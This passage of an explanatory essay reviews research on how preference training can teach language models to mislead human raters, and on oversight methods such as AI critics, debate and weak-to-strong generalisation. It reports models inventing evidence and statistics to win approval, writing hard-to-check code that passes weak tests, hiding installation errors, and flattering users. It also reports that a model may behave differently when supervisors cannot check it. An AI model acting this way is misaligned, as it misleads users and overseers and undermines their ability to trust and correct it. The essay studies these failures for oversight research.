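| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

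Correctness barely changed in any of the three set-ups. In the first row, people judging the trained model did worse than chance. Raters tried at least as hard with the trained models. They used the full three minutes for both reading models, spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found the invented evidence in them more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

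The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on tests than on reading the code. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3%, but its layout made the mistake easy to find.

When the team rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

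### What the critics found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, argue that faults in the set-up produced much of the effect. During training, the code cut each passage to a small fraction of its length. When they used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, about 86–88% lacked enough information to answer the question, so the model had little chance to learn to answer correctly. The reward models received the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage, so they had no way to reward the model for being right.

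The critics reran the experiment with the general reward model. In the original set-up, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then supplied the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but without the full passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell during training as it had originally. They did not repeat the human study or retest the other reward model.

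Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long text, and they say that cutting inputs short is common in popular training software.

The critique greatly weakens the reading experiment as evidence about ordinary preference training. The model had so little of the passage that it could raise its reward only by arguing better, so the design effectively fixed in advance the quality that raters couldn't see. The rerun suggests that when a model can improve honestly, training will often lead it to do so. But the experiment is still evidence about people, because the evaluators had the full passage and accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained.

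The programming result is less affected. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged dense code, but the critics say they would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the effect. Another weakness is the two-test reward, which the team chose to imitate hurried evaluators. A developer with more tests would presumably use them.

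### Rewarding persuasion alone

In a more recent experiment, the model had the facts it needed. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small model played the prosecutor and had a fixed list of evidence for each case. A larger model played a juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

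When a 4-billion-parameter model played the prosecutor against a juror whose belief in the defendant's guilt started at 10%, training increased the average rise in that belief from 0.49 to 0.86. After training, the model invented more than six claims per trial, up from about one. It also invented more claims in conversations about house viewings and nutrition, which it had not practised.

Across 8,800 trials, arguments that used logic tended to move the juror further, and so did arguments that used false information or misrepresented the evidence. The reward did not depend on whether an argument was honest, so training could favour whichever methods were easiest to learn. The model also became worse at recognising invented claims when asked about them directly, so it may not have recognised some of its own inventions as false.

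This is an extreme case, since developers don't usually train an assistant only to change someone's mind. The same model acted as the juror and counted the invented claims. The experiment adds to the reading study by showing that having the evidence does not prevent invention when the reward depends only on the listener's belief.

### When looking better and being better come apart

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove what must happen when raters see only part of what an agent does. Let J be the true average value of the agent's behaviour, and J_obs the average value that raters would estimate from what they see. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which they overestimate it, counting zero when they don't, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

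$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^{+} - E^{-}$$

Suppose the truly best behaviour and the behaviour that looks best are different, and neither is best by the other standard. The second has a higher J_obs but a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. It must therefore have a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻, or both.

Lang and colleagues call the rise in E⁺ deceptive inflation. In their example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose the user values a skipped installation at 0, a failure with a visible error at −5 and a hidden failure at −6. If the user sees an empty log and thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it skipped the step, the log looks worth −1.2. When an installation fails, hiding the error therefore raises its apparent value from −5 to −1.2 while lowering its true value from −5 to −6. Hiding the error would lower the apparent value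 only if the user thought concealment was more than 83% likely.

A fall in E⁻ can also be harmful if the agent gives up something valuable to correct an underestimate. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. For example, if a user distrusts an empty log, the agent may print long reports of successful installations that the user would rather not read. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

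More comparisons don't remove these incentives, because the proof already assumes an unlimited number. Even if a developer also knows exactly what raters believe when they see an empty log, comparisons may still leave the goal ambiguous. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so no set of choices between logs can show how much the user minds the agent switching them off when the installation succeeds.

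Lang and colleagues added the rater's beliefs to the training method in four small simulated cases where standard training had failed. The new method found the best behaviour in three of them, though the team attributed one of those successes to luck. The theorem identifies which behaviour earns the most reward, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular language model will find it. It also assumes that raters follow the usual preference formula without further mistakes, which the team considers optimistic.

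### Pushing a score too far

A reward model can also miss things that its raters would notice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training pushes a reward model's score too far, which is known as overoptimisation. To avoid paying for so many human judgements, they replaced the human raters with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against the smaller models, and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true score.

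If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score R followed these formulas closely:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the small reward model's score keeps climbing. The best-of-n curve has the same shape as the earlier example in which c fell during training. It peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

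If quality and error both follow bell curves, random error alone can't produce the fall. It shrinks the gain but never reverses it, as in the earlier model of a noisy judge. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

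With more comparisons, the peak comes later, but the delay grows slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit on the true gain that grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of their model, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by about 40%. They tested this with up to 300,000 comparisons, again using a large reward model in place of people. The formula fitted well, though for the smallest reward model it was hard to distinguish from growth in proportion to log M. The trend continued when random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels.

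Training directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, has the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), win rates judged by GPT-4 followed the same formula as the reinforcement-learning results. Correcting for length didn't remove the decline in win rates and may have made it worse, so length was not the only feature that training exaggerated.

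Fresh comparisons help with this kind of failure. In Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds βd log k to the final score. But this gain depends on the new labels being right. The labels in their experiment came from a large reward model that was right by definition, and they point out that real labellers may choose outputs that only appear to match what they want. New comparisons from the same labellers would repeat that mistake in every round.

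### Confident and agreeable answers

Raters can have all the information they need and still reward the wrong thing. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive (Hosking et al., 2023) and sycophantic ones, which flatter readers or agree with them (Sharma et al., 2023).

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has created incentives to mislead people in real products, but they distinguish this from training on the judgments of hired raters. The distinction matters for sycophancy because someone who asks a chatbot about their own business plan may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant, while a hired rater has less reason to care. But the rater can still prefer a confident answer to a hesitant one, especially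 when neither is easy to check.

### Three faults with different cures

When raters choose badly, the cause may be random error, a shared bias or missing information. Suppose rater i gives an output the score

$$S_i = V + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where εᵢ is that rater's random error and b is a bias that all the raters share, such as extra credit for flattery. Hidden quality H doesn't appear because none of them can see it. The average of m raters' scores is

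$$\bar S = V + b + \bar\varepsilon$$

If the raters' errors are independent, the typical size of the last term shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, so nine raters cut it to a third. Adding raters does not change the bias b, and H is still missing.

**Random error** comes from lapses of attention, differences in mood and close calls. More raters or more comparisons reduce it, so training can tolerate many wrong labels when the errors are random.

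Reducing **shared bias** requires raters with different tastes, better instructions or a correction for the bias. Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length after their labellers had compared the summaries. Developers can only correct for a bias they know about, and correcting one may leave others.

When raters lack information, they need a better view of the work, more time or some way to check it. If OpenAI had asked 100 people to watch the original video of the robot hand, most would probably have made the same mistake. More skilled raters wouldn't have done much better, because the video didn't show what they needed to know.

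Wen and colleagues' first reading result shows how adding raters can backfire. Suppose every wrong answer is equally convincing and raters make independent mistakes. Before the model is trained, each rater accepts 41% of its wrong answers, and a majority vote of nine would accept only 29%. After training, each rater accepts 65%, and the majority vote would accept 83%, because voting amplifies whatever most raters already believe. The error rate rose for 71% of the raters, so the increase did not come from a few gullible people.

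A developer can distinguish the last two faults by giving raters the missing facts and asking again. Raters who now choose the better output lacked information, while those who understand the facts and still choose the worse one have a bias. The two faults often occur together, because a rater who can't check a claim has to rely on something else, such as how confident it sounds. This can easily happen when raters have only three minutes with a long passage.

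### Why the developer may not notice

Developers often measure progress by asking evaluators to compare a new model's outputs with the old one's. If the evaluators have the same blind spot as the raters who supplied the training data, they will repeat the raters' mistakes. In the visible-and-hidden example, an evaluator who sees only V will prefer a best-of-16 output to a fresh one 94% of the time, whatever the value of c. But when c is −1.5, the best-of-16 output is actually better only about 17% of the time.

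In Wen and colleagues' experiment, a developer who looked only at human approval would have concluded that all three models had improved. The team knew this was wrong because it could check the models' reading answers against answers settled by people with no time limit, and their programs against an average of 34 tests per problem.

Developers can catch many failures by reading a few outputs, such as summaries that score well on an automatic measure but are barely readable. Wen and colleagues warn that this may not work when training has made outputs more convincing to people, because developers may be convinced too. They also tried a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input. It detected faulty code almost perfectly in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code, but it did little better than guessing on the incorrect programs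 in Wen and colleagues' study.

Some of the earlier evidence that models can beat their demonstrators is more vulnerable to this problem than the rest. A rater can read a whole Reddit post and check a short summary against it, so the rater can see most of what makes the summary good or bad. The game scores in the Atari experiments didn't depend on anyone's opinion. The 56% win rate in the web-research study is less reliable, because the same kind of contractor supplied the training comparisons and judged the result, without independently checking whether the claims were true.

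## Can help with judging restore the advantage?

A contractor who can't check every claim in an answer might still judge it well if someone pointed out the wrong one. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike bases his plan on this idea. He imagines a language model that writes an entire codebase with more subtle bugs than a person could find. A second model points out possible bugs, and the person only has to check whether each one is real.

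People can train the second model with ordinary feedback, because they can tell whether a reported bug is real. Leike sorts tasks into levels. People can judge level-one tasks alone, level-two tasks with an assistant trained only on level-one tasks, and so on. The codebase is on level two if people can confirm each reported bug themselves. If confirming a bug takes a complicated test case, they may need another assistant to check it for mistakes, which would put the codebase on level three.

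*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) compares these levels to a hierarchy of problem classes in complexity theory. In NP, a solution is quick to check. One level up, a solution is good if no valid objection to it exists, and only the objections have to be quick to check. A person who can recognise a valid objection could therefore supervise work that they could neither produce nor check alone, as long as the assistant finds an objection whenever there is one.

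### What has to hold at each step

Suppose a rater compares two outputs, one sound and one with a serious flaw. Let h be the chance that the rater notices the flaw, and f the chance that the rater wrongly believes the sound output has one. If the rater sees a flaw in only one output, they choose the other, and otherwise they guess. If the two chances are independent, then

$$P(\text{rater picks the sound output}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{h-f}{2}$$

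An unaided rater with h = 30% and f = 10% is right 60% of the time. An assistant that raises h to 60% and f to 15% brings this to 72.5%. But if the assistant raises h to 60% and f to 40%, because it invents flaws that the rater believes, the rater is still right only 60% of the time.

For the chain to work, four things must be true at every step:

1. The assistant finds flaws that the rater would miss. It may not if it learned from the same data as the model it criticises and has the same blind spots.
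2. The rater can tell a real flaw from an invented one after seeing the assistant's explanation.
3. Judging the assistant is easier than judging the work, and the chain ends with something a person can judge alone.
4. The developer knows which level a task is on, and so when to trust the assistant.

The third condition can fail when a question leads back to itself. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, how to solve climate change may depend on complex economic questions, which may in turn require predicting the effects of climate change. Leike accepts that many tasks probably lie outside the hierarchy. He calls the fourth condition a core open problem, because a model may be better than its supervisors at recognizing when they can't check its work, and may behave differently in those cases.

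Small failures also add up. If each of five independent steps works 90% of the time, all five work only 59% of the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) recounts a study by Engels and colleagues that measured how well weaker systems supervise stronger ones in four games, including debate and a search for backdoors in code. For a given difference in ability, supervision succeeded most often in debate, but success in all four games fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

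### Written critiques

To test whether help works on a task with no answer key, researchers can plant flaws and check whether judges with help find more of them. Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to summarise one aspect of a text, then write a second summary with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. Other labellers looked for flaws in the summaries, some of them with up to eight critiques from a model. In one typical example, a summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom. The model's critique was that the setting was a video game, which a reader could confirm from the story's last words, "Minecraft Steve".

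Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers of the flawed summaries judged 71% of the other criticisms made with help to be valid, and 73% of those made without. But labellers made more criticisms with help. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. So help probably raised h, but it may also have raised f.

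Preference training needs better comparisons, but the evidence that critiques improve them is weaker. Saunders and colleagues first gave critiques to people comparing two answers, and treated the combined verdict of five unaided people as correct. Critiques written by people improved accuracy, but those written by the model produced a small gain that could have been chance. The team moved on to flaw-finding because its effects were easier to measure. The task also left little room for improvement, since labellers could judge a summary in about ten minutes without help.

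An assistant is also limited to the flaws it can put into words. To measure this limit, Saunders and colleagues compared three abilities of the same model:

- **Producing** is the average quality of the model's answers.
- **Detecting** is the average quality when the model writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to be flawed.
- **Explaining** is the average quality when the model writes two answers and a critique of each, a person rates how serious each critique is, and the answer with the less serious critique wins.

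When a model is better at detecting flaws than explaining them, it can apparently detect flaws that it doesn't describe. This happened with the summaries and a logic puzzle. On the summaries, the gap was about the same for small and large models, so greater ability alone didn't close it. Models did better at explaining than detecting in addition and reading comprehension, where a program that had the right answers checked the critiques in place of a person. Saunders and colleagues suspect that this check gave explaining its advantage.

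Saunders and colleagues suggest that the gap in the summaries may arise because the model associates a labeller's style with flawed summaries, without having detected any specific flaw. But if a model does detect errors it can't explain, its critiques won't help raters catch them.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied critiques to a harder task. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described each one. They then ranked several critiques of the code, knowing one bug that a good critique should mention. The team used these rankings to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family.

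CriticGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also invented more bugs and made more trivial complaints than people. Reviewers who started from its critique and could delete or edit its comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and included fewer invented ones.

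The length of the critic's critiques can be adjusted, and longer critiques report more real bugs but also more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training. By the formula above, a longer critique helps as long as it raises h more than it raises f. That depends on how well raters reject false reports, so the best length for an expert may be too long for a novice.

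The researchers also ran a simpler version of CriticGPT, which wrote one critique instead of searching among several, on a large set of ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor saw the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This shows that a critic can find work worth reviewing again, but part of the difference may come from the critic selecting which answers people looked at. Some contractors may also have believed false criticisms.

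Leike describes a stricter experiment in a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People judged whether programs were correct without being able to run them, and the researchers used tests to determine the right answers. People with the critic were more accurate on average, but the difference could have been due to chance, and Leike considered the result inconclusive.

Even a clear gain in accuracy wouldn't show that critiques produce better models. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal experiment would be to train one model on assisted ratings and another on unaided ones, then compare their code, but this was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better code, and warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own. Newer models can presumably find far more bugs than CriticGPT could, but they may also be better at making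 an invented bug sound real.

### Making the work itself easier to check

Instead of adding a critic, developers can ask the model for work in a form that raters can check, such as the answers with references in the web-research study. But a cited passage can support a claim and still be wrong, and a model that chooses its own references can leave out the ones that contradict its answer.

An expert can also help by writing a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain or avoid. For a question about chest pain, a doctor might give five points for advising the patient to call an ambulance and take away five for recommending a dangerous drug. A language model then checks each item, and the total becomes the reward. The doctor writes the rubric once, and the model can use it to score thousands of answers. Like a set of tests for a program, a rubric covers only what its writer thought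 to check. If the doctor didn't think to penalise invented clinical trials, an answer that cites one loses no points, and training may favour such answers if they score higher on other items.

Leike's later talk describes a way to train a model to write solutions that others can check. On school mathematics problems, one model tried to solve each problem correctly and convince a small checking model that it was right. Another model tried to convince the checker of a wrong solution. The checker learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. As training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution became better at recognising correct solutions and took less time. When the team rewarded a model only for correct answers, people became worse at judging its solutions.

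The models trained to be checkable solved fewer problems than they probably could have. Leike thinks the mistake was to make each model do all its reasoning in the solution it showed the checker. A model could instead work out the problem privately and then write a clear solution, but the team had not tried this.

### Splitting a long task into parts

Someone who hasn't read a novel can't easily judge a summary of it. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by dividing each book into short sections. A model summarised each section, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had a summary of the whole book. At each stage, labellers judged a summary only against the text the model had been given. Wu and colleagues estimate that having people read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much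 per example.

The researchers tested the method on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the model had never seen. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the others. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and more than 15% scored 5, a score that some human summaries also received. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than people's and often read like lists of events.

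Some of the errors come from the splitting. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for a character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking for a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. Summaries of a mystery's early chapters may omit a clue that looks unimportant until the last chapter. If an important detail has a 90% chance of surviving each of three rounds of summarising, it has a 73% chance of reaching the final summary. Labellers in the later rounds can't notice a missing detail, because they see only the earlier summaries.

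The study also provides the fair comparison of demonstrations and judgements that was too expensive for Stiennon and colleagues. The same trained labellers wrote summaries of short sections and compared the model's summaries of them. A model trained on 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons did about as well as one trained on 10,000 demonstrations. A model trained on 10,000 of each clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations. Labellers made comparisons three times as fast as demonstrations, so the better model took about two-thirds as much of their time as the model trained on demonstrations alone.

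This is good evidence that comparisons can be a better use of labellers' time once a model has learned the basics from demonstrations. But it comes from sections short enough for labellers to read, so it shows the advantage of judging only where people could already judge without help. When Wu and colleagues moved from training on the early parts of books to training on whole books, the summaries of whole books didn't improve.

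### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI models argue for different answers and a less informed judge pick one. They hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending it. A member of the audience at Leike's first talk has learned to use the same approach with physicists, who often make claims about quantum gravity that are hard for an outsider to follow, by getting two of them to argue with each other.

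*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this with questions about science-fiction stories, each with two possible answers. The debaters could read the story but the judge could not. Software marked which of the debaters' quotations came from the story, and the judge was told to trust only those. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise.

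| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | Model judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one another model rated most likely to convince the judge. Model judges became less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive, which is consistent with Wen and colleagues' experiment with misleading arguments. But in debates, greater persuasiveness improved the judges' accuracy because it helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent.

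Part of the reason may be that an opponent can point to evidence the other side leaves out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an earlier study by Michael and colleagues in which judges with a single adviser often made mistakes because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. The verified quotations also matter because neither debater could pass off an invented passage as real.

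Debate looks less helpful when the judge lacks ability rather than information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models to judge stronger ones on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on all nine. When only the debaters could read the source text, judges also did better with debate than when they answered alone, but not better than when they could read the text themselves. On the other tasks, where the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate gave little or no advantage over answering alone.

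This makes sense if debate mainly helps by showing the judge the right evidence. A quotation can settle who did what in a story, but a judge who can't follow a proof may not be able to tell which of two objections to it is sound. Kenton and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that developers train models to answer questions but rarely to judge debates. The debaters weren't trained for the experiment either, so it doesn't show what would happen if models practised debating for a reward.

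In a version closer to real use, the model chose which answer to defend. When it argued alone, it convinced the judge equally often whether its choice was right or wrong, so training on those verdicts could have reinforced its mistakes. When an opponent argued the other side, the judge rejected far more of the wrong choices and slightly more of the right ones.

Results with people are more encouraging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested judges on ten scientific and technological discoveries that require specialist knowledge. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a gain that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.028), though they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The paper also claims that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value for that gain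 is 1.0, so it is not evidence of a benefit. Weaker language models improved in some settings and got worse in others.

A less competitive format may suit weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their differences step by step. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. These figures come from a single pair of models. The weak judge may find an agreed account easier to follow than two competing arguments. But if both models make the same mistake, they have no disagreement to resolve, so the process won't bring the mistake to the judge's attention.

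Ordinary debate has the same weakness. In most of these experiments, the researchers made sure that one of the two answers was right and had a model defend it. But in training, both outputs may contain the same security hole, and in that case neither debater gains by mentioning it.

### Relying on generalisation instead

Developers could also train a model on tasks that people can judge without help, and hope that what it learns carries over to harder ones. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this in 2023, and Leike describes the work in a later talk. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. If the small model scores 60% and the large one would score 80% if trained on correct labels, a score of 70% means that the large model has recovered half of the difference.

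The larger model can do better than its supervisor for the same reason that training can tolerate noisy raters. If the larger model can't find a pattern in the small model's mistakes, it may learn the underlying rule rather than the mistakes. But if the mistakes follow a pattern, it can learn that too.

The large models did clearly better than their supervisors on a range of standard language tasks, even when they had been pretrained with thousands of times as much computing power as the supervisors. They did only slightly better at predicting which chatbot response people would prefer, the task Leike cared about most because it is the job of a reward model. He takes this as some evidence that ordinary RLHF will stop scaling when models become much better than their raters, since the models would then learn to do only about as well as the raters can judge.

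Leike acknowledges that the evidence is indirect, because people are not small language models. People's mistakes may be harder for a large model to imitate than a small model's, which would help it, or easier, because its pretraining text is full of them. He also suggests combining generalisation with assistants, so that raters can judge as much as possible and the model doesn't have to generalise as far.

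### Is judging easier by enough?

Leike most wants to supervise AI on alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. If AI could do this research and people could judge it, the results might help people supervise stronger systems. He argues that such research must be easier to judge than to produce, because otherwise researchers could not convince one another, and each would have to come up with every good idea independently.

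Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in a series of essays in 2024. He wrote that a paper takes him months or years to write, but that he can tell within a couple of hours whether someone else's is good. He expected teams of experts to spend a lot of time on every training example and catch much of the misbehaviour of models somewhat smarter than themselves. But he conceded that this approach has limits, since GPT-2 or even GPT-3 couldn't reliably detect misbehaviour by GPT-4, even though detecting it is easier than producing it.

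One critic replied that even this claim was too strong. A couple of hours may be enough to recognise a terrible paper, but not to tell an adequate one from an excellent one. In psychology, researchers spent years building on findings that later failed to replicate. After a year and dozens of papers, researchers still did not know whether direct preference optimisation was better than the usual reinforcement learning for the most capable models. The critic also doubted that companies would pay experts to study every example when automatic checks can grade huge numbers of them almost for free.

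The critic accepts that judging research is probably somewhat easier than doing it, but doubts that the difference is large enough to make automated alignment research safe to rely on. How large it needs to be depends on the consequences of a mistake. If many AI systems pursue different ideas in parallel, they can test one another's results, and wrongly approving a few papers may only waste computing time. But a single wrong approval could be disastrous if a developer relies on that paper to decide that a powerful system is safe.
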